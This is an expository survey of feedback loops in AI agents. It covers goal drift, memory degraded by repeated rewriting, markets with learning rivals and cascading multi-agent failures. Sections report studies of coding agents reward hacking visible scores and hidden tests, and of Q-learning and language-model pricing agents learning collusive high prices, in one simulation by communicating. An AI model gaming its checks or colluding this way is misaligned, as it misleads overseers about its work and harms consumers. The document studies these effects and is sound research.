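Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its instructed goal. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Inherited Goal Drift*, using live models in a simulated stock market. The agent manages a fund and is told to maximise profit, while stakeholders send messages pressing it to buy low-emission stocks instead. If the agent invests its whole budget, the drift score is the share invested in the wrong stocks.

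Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, while the newer models hardly drifted. The researchers then gave the newer models the record of one drifting GPT-4o-mini run and had them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it fully.

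In a harder version, the instructions were to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then maximise profit. GPT-4o-mini ran those 32 steps and the next ten before another model took over. Of the models that took over, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten steps. Many of the others put new money into profitable stocks but kept the environmental stocks they had inherited. The score counts those holdings as drift, so it doesn't distinguish pursuing the wrong goal from failing to undo an earlier action.

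These records came from a different model. In the closest test of an agent's own output, a model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to cutting emissions without announcing it in the conversation. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the GPT and Gemini models switched to cutting emissions.

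The effect also depended on the environment. In a simulated emergency room, where agents ranked patients, most models recovered well from an inherited record. The study is good evidence that a model can resist pressure in a clean context and still follow a bad record. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens now, because the models date from 2025 and the main takeover test used a single GPT-4o-mini run.

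*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives more alarming projections, based on simulated workflows with no live models. In the simulations, drift appears after a median of 73 interactions, and drifting systems succeed 42 percent less often. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence of what real agents do.

### Notes that the agent keeps rewriting

A summary can lose a fact or distort it. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports a case in which facts were lost but not distorted. After Claude's context of 2,000 drug facts was compressed about 37-fold, the model answered 40 percent of 20 test questions correctly and reported that the information was missing for the rest. An agent that detects a missing fact can look it up again.

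Distortion is harder to notice. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a hypothetical user who likes mild spicy food. One rewrite changes this to "likes spicy food" and the next to "loves very spicy food", until the agent recommends ghost-pepper wings. The paper reports no experiment.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated rewriting with live models. The researchers took 19 grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, gave it the correct solutions and had it update a set of written lessons after each puzzle. By the tenth round, its accuracy on those puzzles had fallen from 100 to 52.6 percent. When it instead wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, its accuracy stayed at 100 percent. Both methods used the same correct solutions, so the repeated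 rewriting caused the drop.

The drop from 100 percent probably overstates the usual effect, because the researchers chose puzzles the model had already solved. On a wider set of 33 puzzles, averaged over ten runs, accuracy was 58.5 percent without memory and 38.5 percent after ten rounds of rewriting.

The lessons failed because the model grouped puzzles that only looked alike, left out the conditions under which a lesson applied, or fitted a lesson too closely to the few cases it had seen. In another test, coding agents managed their own memory over 400 steps and could revise or delete anything in it. The table shows their accuracy in percent.

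| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four models' scores fell from their peaks, but some decline is expected because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. It is fairer to compare each model with and without memory. After 400 steps, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored worse with memory than without it, GLM 5.2 scored the same, and Claude Sonnet 5 still scored better.

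### Revising against a score

Many coding agents write a program, measure it, keep the best version and revise that. The kept version is the agent's own output, and its score is the evidence that it is good. Choosing the version with the best score can by itself make that evidence misleading. Suppose that no edit changes a program's speed, but each measurement has a random error of about 2 percent. The best of 10 versions will look about 3 percent faster than the original, and the best of 100 about 5 percent faster. Real scores also have systematic flaws, and once an edit raises the score through one of them, later revisions build on that edit.

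*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 study from the company Weco AI, measured this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5. In 43 tasks, agents spent 100 steps speeding up small programs for graphics processors. They saw how fast each program ran on its own, but the real test was whether it sped up the training of a complete model. In ten other tasks, they wrote algorithms for problems such as scheduling and packing, and saw scores on only some of the test cases.

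The visible score improved without any real improvement in 73.8 percent of the graphics runs and 46.8 percent of the algorithm runs. In the graphics tasks, the gap between visible and real success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. The study counts every such run as reward hacking. This broad definition includes both tricks that exploited the test and honest improvements that made no difference to training.

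Asking the agents to review their own work for signs of cheating had mixed effects. When they did this after every new best score, the rate of reward hacking fell from 78.5 to 59.1 percent in the graphics tasks but rose from 44.1 to 64.8 percent in the algorithm tasks. Reviews at random steps helped in the graphics tasks at a probability of 0.15 per step but not at 0.1 or 0.2, which suggests that part of the apparent benefit was due to chance.

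*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger study by the same group, had coding agents build 30 programs, from a small text parser to an operating system. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and hidden tests checked them in combination. Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden ones was 43 to 48 points lower. More steps did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings widened it.

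Repeated selection doesn't always have this effect. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), agents rewrote their own harness over many generations, and an algorithm kept versions with good grades. On graphics tasks that weren't used for grading, later generations reward hacked less than earlier ones. The study doesn't identify which rewrites were responsible.

### When errors settle, grow or take over

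Other experiments found that drift levels off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, had three open models play customers in τ-bench and measured at each turn how far the models' word probabilities differed from GPT-4.1's. Over about ten turns, the difference stayed within a limited range. Reminding the models of their goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the level at which the difference settled, from an estimated 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B.

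A simple version of their model explains both outcomes. Let D be the amount of drift, c the new drift added at each turn and k the share of existing drift that gets corrected:

D(next) = (1 − k)D + c

If k is between 0 and 1, drift settles at c/k. For example, if each turn adds 2 units of drift (c = 2) and corrects a fifth of the total (k = 0.2), drift settles at 10 units. Without correction, it reaches 100 units after 50 turns. If existing errors produce more errors, k is negative and drift accelerates.

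Dongre and colleagues estimated the correction by comparing each turn's drift with the change that followed. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because random measurement error makes a high reading likely to be followed by a lower one even when nothing is being corrected. Ten turns are also too few to rule out slow growth in drift. GPT-4.1 read the same conversation as the models it was compared with, so the measure would miss any drift they shared.

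The model still helps predict when drift is likely to settle, grow or accelerate. Drift should settle when something outside the loop keeps correcting it, such as the original instructions, a user who objects or a tool result that contradicts the agent. It should grow when each summary replaces its source, because nothing is left to correct the summary. Drift can accelerate when the agent selects for its own errors, as happens when it optimises a flawed score.

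A memory can also go to one of two extremes, mostly true or mostly false. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, tested live models with a memory that only grows. The memory began with ten records about an invented company, nine of which gave the same false figure. At each step, the model saw eight records chosen at random and answered a question about the figure, and the harness added the answer to the memory. After 150 steps, the memory was mostly false in 173 of 220 runs, mostly true in 39 and in between in 8.

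Early answers could decide the outcome. In two runs with Gemma 3 27B, seven of the first eight records shown to the model were false. In one run the model gave the true figure anyway, and the memory ended up 7 percent false. In the other it repeated the false figure, and the memory ended up 99 percent false. The average of many such runs would be far from the result of almost every individual run.

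The models had no other information about the company, so following the majority was not unreasonable. When the researchers used real facts, such as capital cities, and showed only false records, models repeated the falsehood 71 percent of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41 percent for those they knew best. A model's own knowledge can therefore also correct some errors, but not all. The results also depend on choosing records at random. In one setting, retrieving them by similarity instead changed the share of runs that ended mostly false by 50 percentage points.

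### Breaking the loop

An agent can avoid counting its own guess twice if every record shows where it came from. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends storing each memory's origin, its revisions and the conditions under which it is valid. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) adds that records derived from other records must still identify the original source. Otherwise the agent can mistake a summary of its own guess for a new source.

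But the agent also has to use the mark correctly. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, marking sources changed the outcome only when the marks were related to truth. A mark on the agent's own answers may not be, since those answers may well be right. In Kwon's access test, labelling a memory "unverified" cut wrongful access from 77 to 18 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but didn't reduce it at all with two other models. A stronger instruction not to trust the memory made every model refer all its decisions to someone else, even when the memory was correct.

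Keeping the original records lets an agent correct a bad summary. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) tested a small live model on remembering twelve facts from a long document. The model recalled 33 to 56 percent of them when it repeatedly overwrote its notes with summaries, and about 95 percent when it kept the text and searched it. Lam and colleagues show that if each rewrite adds at most ε of error and the agent restores its notes from the originals every N rewrites, the error stays below about Nε however long the agent runs, provided the restoration works. But original records take up space, slow down searches and can go out of date. Rules that reject anything that contradicts the originals may also block a genuine change, such as a user's new address.

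The agent also has to see the stored facts again. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) gave a coding agent ten facts once and then deleted their source. Without a separate memory, 106 of the agent's later summaries contained none of the facts. With a separate memory, many summaries still left them out, but the harness put the facts back into the prompt each time the agent resumed work.

When an agent checks answers against the world, it adds evidence that it did not produce, and early checks help more than late ones. In Chen and colleagues' memory of ten records, nine of them false, adding 15 verified answers at the start lowers the false share from 90 to 36 percent. If the agent first adds 135 false answers, the same 15 lower it only from 99 to 90 percent. In the experiment, 20 percent of runs ended with a mostly false memory when checks came early, 40 percent when they came late and 47 percent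 when there were none. Checking new records against the memory itself did harm. A rule that admitted only answers agreeing with the majority left the memory about 99 percent false with every model.

An outside check takes time and sometimes money, and the outside source can be wrong too. When Kwon gave three models a reliable staff directory as well as the false memory, all their decisions were correct. That result shows that a second source can help, but not what happens when the directory is also out of date.

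An agent can also restart in a fresh context, with the original instructions and only the facts it has verified. This removes misleading text but not the effects of earlier actions, such as the unsuitable stocks in Menon and colleagues' simulation. The agent also loses useful work and may have to repeat searches. If it loads its old notes into the new context, it reloads their errors too.

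## Other agents that learn and respond

Feedback can also pass through another agent. Suppose two travellers use booking agents that compete for the same few cheap seats. When one agent starts to buy earlier, the other loses seats and learns to buy earlier too, which makes waiting riskier for the first. What each agent has learned about how long it can safely wait is now out of date, even though the airline has changed nothing.

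### Markov games

A Markov game extends the formal model of one agent to several. For two agents, its parts are:

- a set of states;
- a set of actions for each agent;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), the chance of moving from state s to state s′ when agent 1 takes action a₁ and agent 2 takes action a₂ at the same time;
- a reward for each agent, R₁(s, a₁, a₂) and R₂(s, a₁, a₂), which also depends on what both of them do.

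Agent 2's policy, π₂(a₂ | s), is the probability that it chooses a₂ in state s. Agent 1 controls only its own action, so what it experiences as the rules of the world is an average over agent 2's choices:

T₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) × T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), summed over all a₂

The same average, with R₁ in place of T, gives agent 1's expected reward. Suppose one cheap seat is left and agent 1 waits for a round. If agent 2 buys in 10 percent of rounds, there is a 10 percent chance that the seat will be gone. Once agent 2 has learned to buy in 60 percent of rounds, the chance is 60 percent. The airline's rules, T, haven't changed, but T₁ has, so agent 1 is in a non-stationary environment.

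A modeller could make the rules fixed again by adding agent 2's memory and learning process to the state, but agent 1 can't observe those.

### Past data on an agent that responds

When an agent changes its policy, records of another agent's past behaviour may no longer be a good guide, because that behaviour partly depended on what the first agent was doing at the time. By contrast, a booking agent can change its policy and still rely on records of past storms, because a storm closes the airport on one day in ten whatever the agent does.

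Suppose an airline and its rival have both charged 180 euros a seat all year. The airline sells 50 seats a day, and each seat costs it 100 euros, so its daily profit is 4,000 euros. If it cuts its fare to 170 euros and the rival does nothing, it might sell 60 seats and earn 4,200 euros. If the rival matches the cut, it might sell only 51 seats and earn 3,570 euros. The airline can't tell from the year's records how the rival would respond, because both fares stayed at 180 euros throughout.

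The airline could find out by cutting its fare on randomly chosen days and observing what the rival does next. But unlike the weather, a rival can learn from the test, which can change the behavior the airline is trying to measure. The rival may come to expect cuts and start making its own.

Zhang and colleagues classify the uncertainty between interacting agents as irreducible even with complete information. That seems too strong as a general rule, because a program that follows a fixed formula is predictable to anyone who has worked out the formula.

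### The $23 million book

In 2011, two sellers on Amazon offered new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, for more than $1.7 million each, while used copies started at $35.54. *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how the biologist Michael Eisen worked out both sellers' pricing rules by reloading the page. Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price to 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

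One round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. On the second day, Eisen saw bordeebook's price reach $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds at that rate would bring it to about $23.7 million, which matches the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97, again 1.270589 times profnath's. Under the same two rules, bordeebook's price would take about 51 rounds to return to its peak.

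Each rule makes some sense if the other seller's price doesn't respond. Multiplying by 0.9983 makes a seller the cheapest by a tiny margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and needed a markup to cover buying one from profnath if an order came in. Together, the rules raise prices without limit because the product of the two factors is greater than 1. If both sellers had used 0.9983, prices would have fallen by about 0.3 percent a round.

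The price spiral did not require either program to learn. Profnath could also have interpreted a rival price rising 27 percent a day as a sign of soaring demand. The drop on 19 April suggests that bordeebook was responding to profnath's price instead, because its price followed profnath's down in the same ratio. An upper limit on the price in either program would have stopped the spiral.

### Matching pennies

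When both agents learn, their behavior may never settle. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins a point from the other player if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. Suppose each player always picks the side that would have won the previous round. If both start with heads, the other player switches to tails and the matcher follows, then the other player switches back to heads and the matcher follows again. This cycle repeats every four rounds.

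Learning more gradually doesn't help. Let p be the matcher's probability of showing heads and q the other player's. The matcher's expected gain is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so it gains by moving towards heads whenever q is above one half, and the other player gains by moving away from heads whenever p is above one half. With small steps, the two learning rules could be:

p(next) = p + 0.1(q − ½)

q(next) = q − 0.1(p − ½)

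| Round | Matcher's chance of heads (p) | Other player's chance of heads (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 32 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| 47 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 63 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

After 63 rounds, the players' policies have circled the point p = q = ½ once and are further from it than when they started. The squared distance from that point, (p − ½)² + (q − ½)², grows by exactly 1 percent a round, so the policies spiral outwards. After about 330 rounds, one player is showing the same side every time. Over the first circle, each player shows heads close to half the time on average, but the policies themselves don't approach one half.

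To the matcher, this looks like a world whose rewards keep changing, even though the rules of the game stay the same. During the first circle, always showing heads would lose the matcher an average of 0.22 points a round at one time and gain it an average of 0.25 at another.

### Why single-agent guarantees fail

Q-learning shows what goes wrong. A Q-learning program keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward for taking action a in state s. After each step, which brings a reward r and a new state s′, it updates one entry:

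Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here α sets how fast new experience replaces old, δ sets how much later rewards count, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. For one agent in a stationary environment, this process converges to the best policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and some technical conditions hold. It converges because each new experience is another sample of the same unknown quantity.

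Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, explain why the guarantee that a learning program will settle disappears in repeated games. If a rival is experimenting or learning, old entries in the program's table reflect how the rival used to behave. The program may still settle, but nobody can know in advance whether it will. Each program needs to experiment to learn, but doing so makes the environment noisier for the others.

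A common response is to look for an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent could gain by changing its own policy alone. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to show heads half the time. If every agent keeps to its equilibrium policy, T₁ stays fixed. But the concept doesn't explain how learners would reach an equilibrium. There can also be many equilibria, as in a repeated pricing game, where some have high prices and others have low prices. An equilibrium policy can also be too cautious. Against a player who shows heads 70 percent of the time, it earns nothing on average, while always showing heads earns 0.4 points a round.

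An agent can earn those 0.4 points through opponent modelling, which means estimating π₂ from the other agent's past actions and choosing the best response to that estimate. This works well against an opponent that stays the same or changes slowly. If both agents do it, they can start circling again, since picking whatever would have won the last round is a crude form of opponent modelling. A better model would include how the opponent learns, and therefore what it believes about the first agent, but the two agents' beliefs about each other may not both be correct.

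An agent can also anticipate the other agent's next learning step. In matching pennies, if the matcher responds to the value of q it expects after the other player's next update, and the other player does the same with p, the quantity that grew by 1 percent a round without this anticipation shrinks by about 1 percent instead. The players' distance from equilibrium then halves roughly every 140 rounds. If only one player looks ahead, they keep circling the equilibrium at about the same distance. Looking ahead therefore helps only to the extent that the agent's model of the other learner is accurate, and one agent's foresight may not be enough to make both settle.

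### Pricing programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues used the simplest approach, in which each program treats its rival's last price as part of the state and does not account for the rival's learning. Two Q-learning programs repeatedly set prices for similar products that cost 1 to make. The competitive price, which is the equilibrium if the game lasts only one round, is about 1.47. The monopoly price, which maximises the firms' joint profit, is about 1.92. Each program chose from 15 prices and saw both prices from the previous round, which gives 225 states. The programs began with random prices and experimented less over time.

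The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. Across a wide range of settings, they earned 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over competition. In the main setting, the figure was 85 percent with two firms, 64 with three and 56 with four.

In a typical setting, the policies took about 850,000 rounds to settle, which is 97 years at one price change an hour, and they settled only when experimentation had almost ended. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, a 2026 study, finds that more advanced algorithms can learn collusive policies much faster in the same kind of market, though only in some runs.

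To see what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues stopped the learning and forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The rival cut its price too, and then both returned to their old prices, mostly within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 percent of cases, the cut lowered the total profit of the program that made it. Calvano and colleagues conclude that the programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is what economists mean by collusion. They also tested programs that couldn't remember past prices, and others that gave little weight to future profit. Both kinds set prices much closer to the competitive level, as one would expect if high prices depend on punishment.

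### Collusion or poor learning

High prices could instead come from programs that never learned to compete. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) distinguishes collusion from high algorithmic prices in general, and quotes the view that high prices harm consumers whatever their cause. The cause still matters for deciding how to lower prices.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs. It found the same drop and recovery after a forced cut, and the cut lost money in 92 percent of pairs. But when one program was forced to raise its price to the monopoly level, which helps its rival, the rival usually cut its price in the same way. In 914 pairs, the two policies led back to the same prices or price cycle from every one of the 225 states. Prices in those pairs would have recovered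 after any disturbance, so the recovery is not evidence of a response to cheating.

They also held each rival's policy fixed and computed the best plan against it, taking the rival's reactions into account. This plan raised profit by 17.5 percent on average. The programs had missed this profit because they stopped experimenting before finding the better plan. Like the airline that never cuts its fare, each had good information about the prices it normally saw and little about others.

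Another test used a scripted opponent that keeps its price high until someone undercuts it, then charges the competitive price forever. Within four rounds, 77 percent of the trained programs undercut it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed that the programs' tables were large enough to hold a proper punishment rule by writing two such rules by hand in the same format.

Calvano and colleagues found that the programs reached an equilibrium, where each policy is a best response to the other, in about half of their runs, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found this in only one of 1,024 pairs. They think the earlier check missed plans whose gains take several steps to appear, because it changed one step at a time and started only from states that occur in normal play. Training also differed between the studies, but in five pairs that followed the original stopping rule, the best plan still gained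 10.4 percent.

This is strong evidence that a drop and recovery in prices doesn't establish a working threat, but weaker evidence that anyone could exploit such programs in practice, because the firm that gets the 17.5 percent knows its rival's entire policy and faces a rival that has stopped learning. The response to a one-round price cut still makes that cut unprofitable, so it may discourage some undercutting.

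Other work supports the view that high prices don't require threats. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning firms can, with positive probability, settle permanently on high prices without punishment, so a regulator who tests for punishment could miss these cases. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes earlier research in which algorithms with too little memory to make threats still reached high prices if they explored too little. This weakens the argument from Calvano's memoryless programs, whose low prices may be specific to that setting.

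The explanation affects which remedies might work. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs with learning switched off, average prices fell from 67 to 13 percent of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels. A new competitor could therefore bring high prices down, at least for a while. When Calvano and colleagues had earlier tried a similar re-pairing with learning switched on, profits fell sharply and then partly recovered as the new partners adapted to each other over tens of thousands of rounds.

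### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without any such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same two-firm market for 300 rounds. Each agent received up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own notes, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. It could not send messages and was not told that its rival was a program.

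The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One contained a warning against actions that "undermine profitability", and the other contained a note that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more units sold. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopoly's. A seller who wrote either version would have had no reason to expect these prices.

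Fish and colleagues then rewound the runs to an early round and replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The next price rose by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup on average. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. Because everything up to that round was identical, this is good evidence that plans to avoid price wars help keep prices up. However, the researchers also erased the agent's other notes, which may account for part of the effect.

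The agents' measured reactions to each other's prices were weak. With the first version of the instructions, a rival's price cut of 10 cents was followed by a cut of about 1 cent in the next round, or about 2 cents in the long run if the rival kept its price down. The reaction was even weaker with the second version. Reactions this small are consistent with mild punishment, but they would take away little of what a firm gains by undercutting.

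In February 2026, the researchers repeated the first version with a newer model, GPT-5.2, at a high reasoning setting and found the same tendency. The average price was 1.79, about 70 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. The average profit was about 43 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly profit.

Real competitors may use different models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested a mix of models in a market with four firms, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model, each with as little reasoning as its provider allows. The table shows averages over the last 50 of 200 rounds. The profit index is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level.

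| Firms in the market | Profit index | Average price | Runs that settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The GPT firms had the lowest profits and the highest prices. In most of their runs, prices drifted far above the monopoly level and drove buyers away. No market with GPT firms settled in more than 5 of 20 runs, even when only two of the firms used GPT. This one kind of competitor was enough to keep the environment non-stationary for the other firms.

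Some of the high prices were mistakes. In four of the all-Gemini runs, every firm stayed at its opening price of 3.00, and the agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Under Lee's demand formula, each firm earned about 0.03 a round. A firm that cut its price to 2.05 would have earned about 0.46 if the others had stayed at 3.00, and 0.20 even if all of them had matched it immediately, so no threat of a price war could make staying at 3.00 worthwhile.

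Lee's results also show how quickly knowledge of a rival can go out of date. In rounds 2 to 30, Gemini and Claude firms responded to about half of new undercuts by lowering their own prices, but after round 30 they did so only about a fifth of the time. A competitor that learned from the early rounds would have greatly overestimated how risky undercutting was later. In the mixed markets, Gemini did the most to keep prices high but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which priced slightly below it. All the models were cheap and used minimal reasoning, so the ranking may not hold for stronger ones.

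Telling models not to collude may do little. In *Institutional AI* (2026), pairs of models competed over quantities instead of prices. A written prohibition did not reduce collusion, but an outside system of enforcement did. Agents in business may also have more ways to coordinate than these experiments allowed. Fish and colleagues note that in a 2026 business simulation run by Andon Labs, the models could communicate and used this to collude.

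### Predictions that an agent doesn't use

Language models may predict a partner's move correctly and then choose an action that doesn't fit the prediction. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), calls this the literal–functional gap. In matching pennies, for example, the matcher wins a round when both coins show the same side. Against an opponent who always shows heads, a model playing as the matcher might predict heads every round yet show tails in half of them. Its predictions would all be correct, but it would only break even on average.

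The pricing experiments provide indirect evidence of such a gap. Fish and colleagues asked agents with each version of the instructions whether a price below the competitor's would usually sell more, and all 40 answers were yes. The agents had the same knowledge, but one version of the instructions led to much higher prices. GPT-4 also assured a user that it would not help sellers collude. But the planted sentences about price wars and undercutting moved prices in the expected direction, so what a model writes has some influence on what it does.

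A direct test would be to ask the agent for its action and its prediction of the opponent's move in the same round, then compare the action with the best response to that prediction. If the agent predicts badly, it needs better information about its opponent. If it predicts well but acts badly, the harness could calculate the best response from the agent's prediction, provided the payoffs are known.

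## Effects that appear only among many agents

The booksellers' prices rose because two programs responded to each other. In larger groups, agents can cause harm together even when none of them is responding to any other in particular. A system-level effect is a property of a group that cannot be found by testing each agent alone. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that controllers can cause an accident through their interaction even when each one works as designed.

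Many group failures are an accumulation of individual errors and can be predicted from each agent's own success rate. If five agents work in a chain and each independently does its step correctly 95 percent of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵).

Suppose 40 booking agents each try to place a temporary hold on three seats, on a flight with 100 free seats, while a traveller decides. The first 33 agents hold 99 seats, the next gets one, and the last six get none. At most 34 of the held seats will sell, since each traveller needs only one. In a test with a single agent, holding three seats out of 100 would look harmless. If the agents learn that flights fill up quickly, they may place holds earlier and on more seats, which makes the shortage worse.

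Agents can cause system-level effects by competing for a shared resource, such as these seats. They can also fail together because they share a model, or pass errors to one another.

### Agents that fail together

Suppose each of 100 booking agents fails on 2 percent of days. If they fail independently, about two fail on an average day, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is below 1 in 10,000. If they all run the same model and always fail together, all 100 fail on about seven days a year. The average is still two a day, and each agent's record looks the same as it would if failures were independent. But a help desk that can handle ten failures a day would almost always cope in the first case and be overwhelmed about seven times a year in the second.

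Correlated errors also make voting less useful. If three agents are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time. A tester could detect shared mistakes by comparing which questions each agent got wrong, but not from the three accuracy scores alone.

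### When errors spread

Suppose an agent that makes an error passes it to four other agents, each of which accepts it with probability q and passes it to four more. Each error then causes 4q further errors on average, so the expected total, including the original, is

1 + 4q + (4q)² + … = 1/(1 − 4q)

This comes to 5 errors at q = 0.2 and 25 at q = 0.24. When q is 0.25 or higher, the sum grows without limit.

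Testing one agent could measure q, the probability that an agent passes on an error it receives, but not precisely enough to predict how far errors will spread. With 400 planted errors, the standard error at q = 0.2 is 0.02. If each error reaches four other agents, the expected total number of agents that pass it on is 5 at q = 0.2 and 25 at q = 0.24, so the test could barely distinguish the two. The test also doesn't measure how many agents receive each error, which depends on how the group is connected. Cutting the recipients from four to three at q = 0.24 would reduce the expected total from 25 to 3.6.

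Cascade sizes also vary widely around the average. At q = 0.24, a third of errors spread to no other agent, and a few very large cascades raise the average to 25. At q = 0.3, about 60 percent of cascades die out. The rest would continue forever in an unlimited population, but in a real team they stop when no agents are left to convince.

The formula assumes that agents accept errors independently and that nobody corrects them later. An agent that receives the same false claim from two others may treat it as confirmed, much as a single agent can count its own saved guess twice. In *AgentAsk* (2025), annotators examined 824 logs message by message and found cases in which one error led the whole team to fail. This is evidence that errors spread along chains of messages, but it does not give a value for q.

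### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented market case involved trading programs much simpler than current agents. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell almost 1,000 points, or about 9 percent, mostly within minutes, and then recovered much of the loss. Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

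According to the report's summary, quoted in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly, were among the first buyers. As trading volume rose, the program sold faster, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

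A simplified version shows how such a loop can make trading volume grow without limit. Suppose the program sells a tenth as many contracts each minute as the whole market traded in the previous minute, and each of those contracts changes hands n times before the minute ends. If all other trading has a steady volume B per minute, total volume settles at B/(1 − 0.1n) when n is below 10. That is twice B when n is 5 and ten times B when n is 9. When n is 10 or more, volume keeps growing. The formula is the same as the one for spreading errors, with resales in place of accepted errors.

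FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* cites the regulators' report that high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds after 2:45 p.m. This was nearly half of the total volume, but it added only about 200 contracts to their holdings. The fall in prices had already spread from futures to shares, because traders who bought the cheaper futures sold shares at the same time. A five-second halt in futures trading then interrupted the selling, and prices began to recover.

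No program had to malfunction for this to happen. Trading volume is a reasonable guide to how much a market can absorb if the trading reflects real demand. The crash is strong evidence that sensible automated rules can produce bad results together, although the selling program was not the only cause. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said there was "no one culprit", because bad economic news from Europe had already unsettled the market and buyers were scarce. Other explanations include deliberate market manipulation.

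### Failures in teams of language models

Teams of language-model agents often divide a task and send one another text. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined seven such team designs, which failed on 41 to 87 percent of their tasks. Six experts studied about 150 trajectories, averaging over 15,000 lines each, and sorted the failures into 14 types to form the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). A language model, which agreed well with human experts in a check, then used it to classify failures in 1,642 trajectories.

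| Category | Share of failures | Most common type |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning |
| Checking the result | 24% | Checking it incorrectly |

In one run, an agent that handled a phone app didn't tell its supervisor what format a username needed. The supervisor didn't ask, so the logins kept failing.

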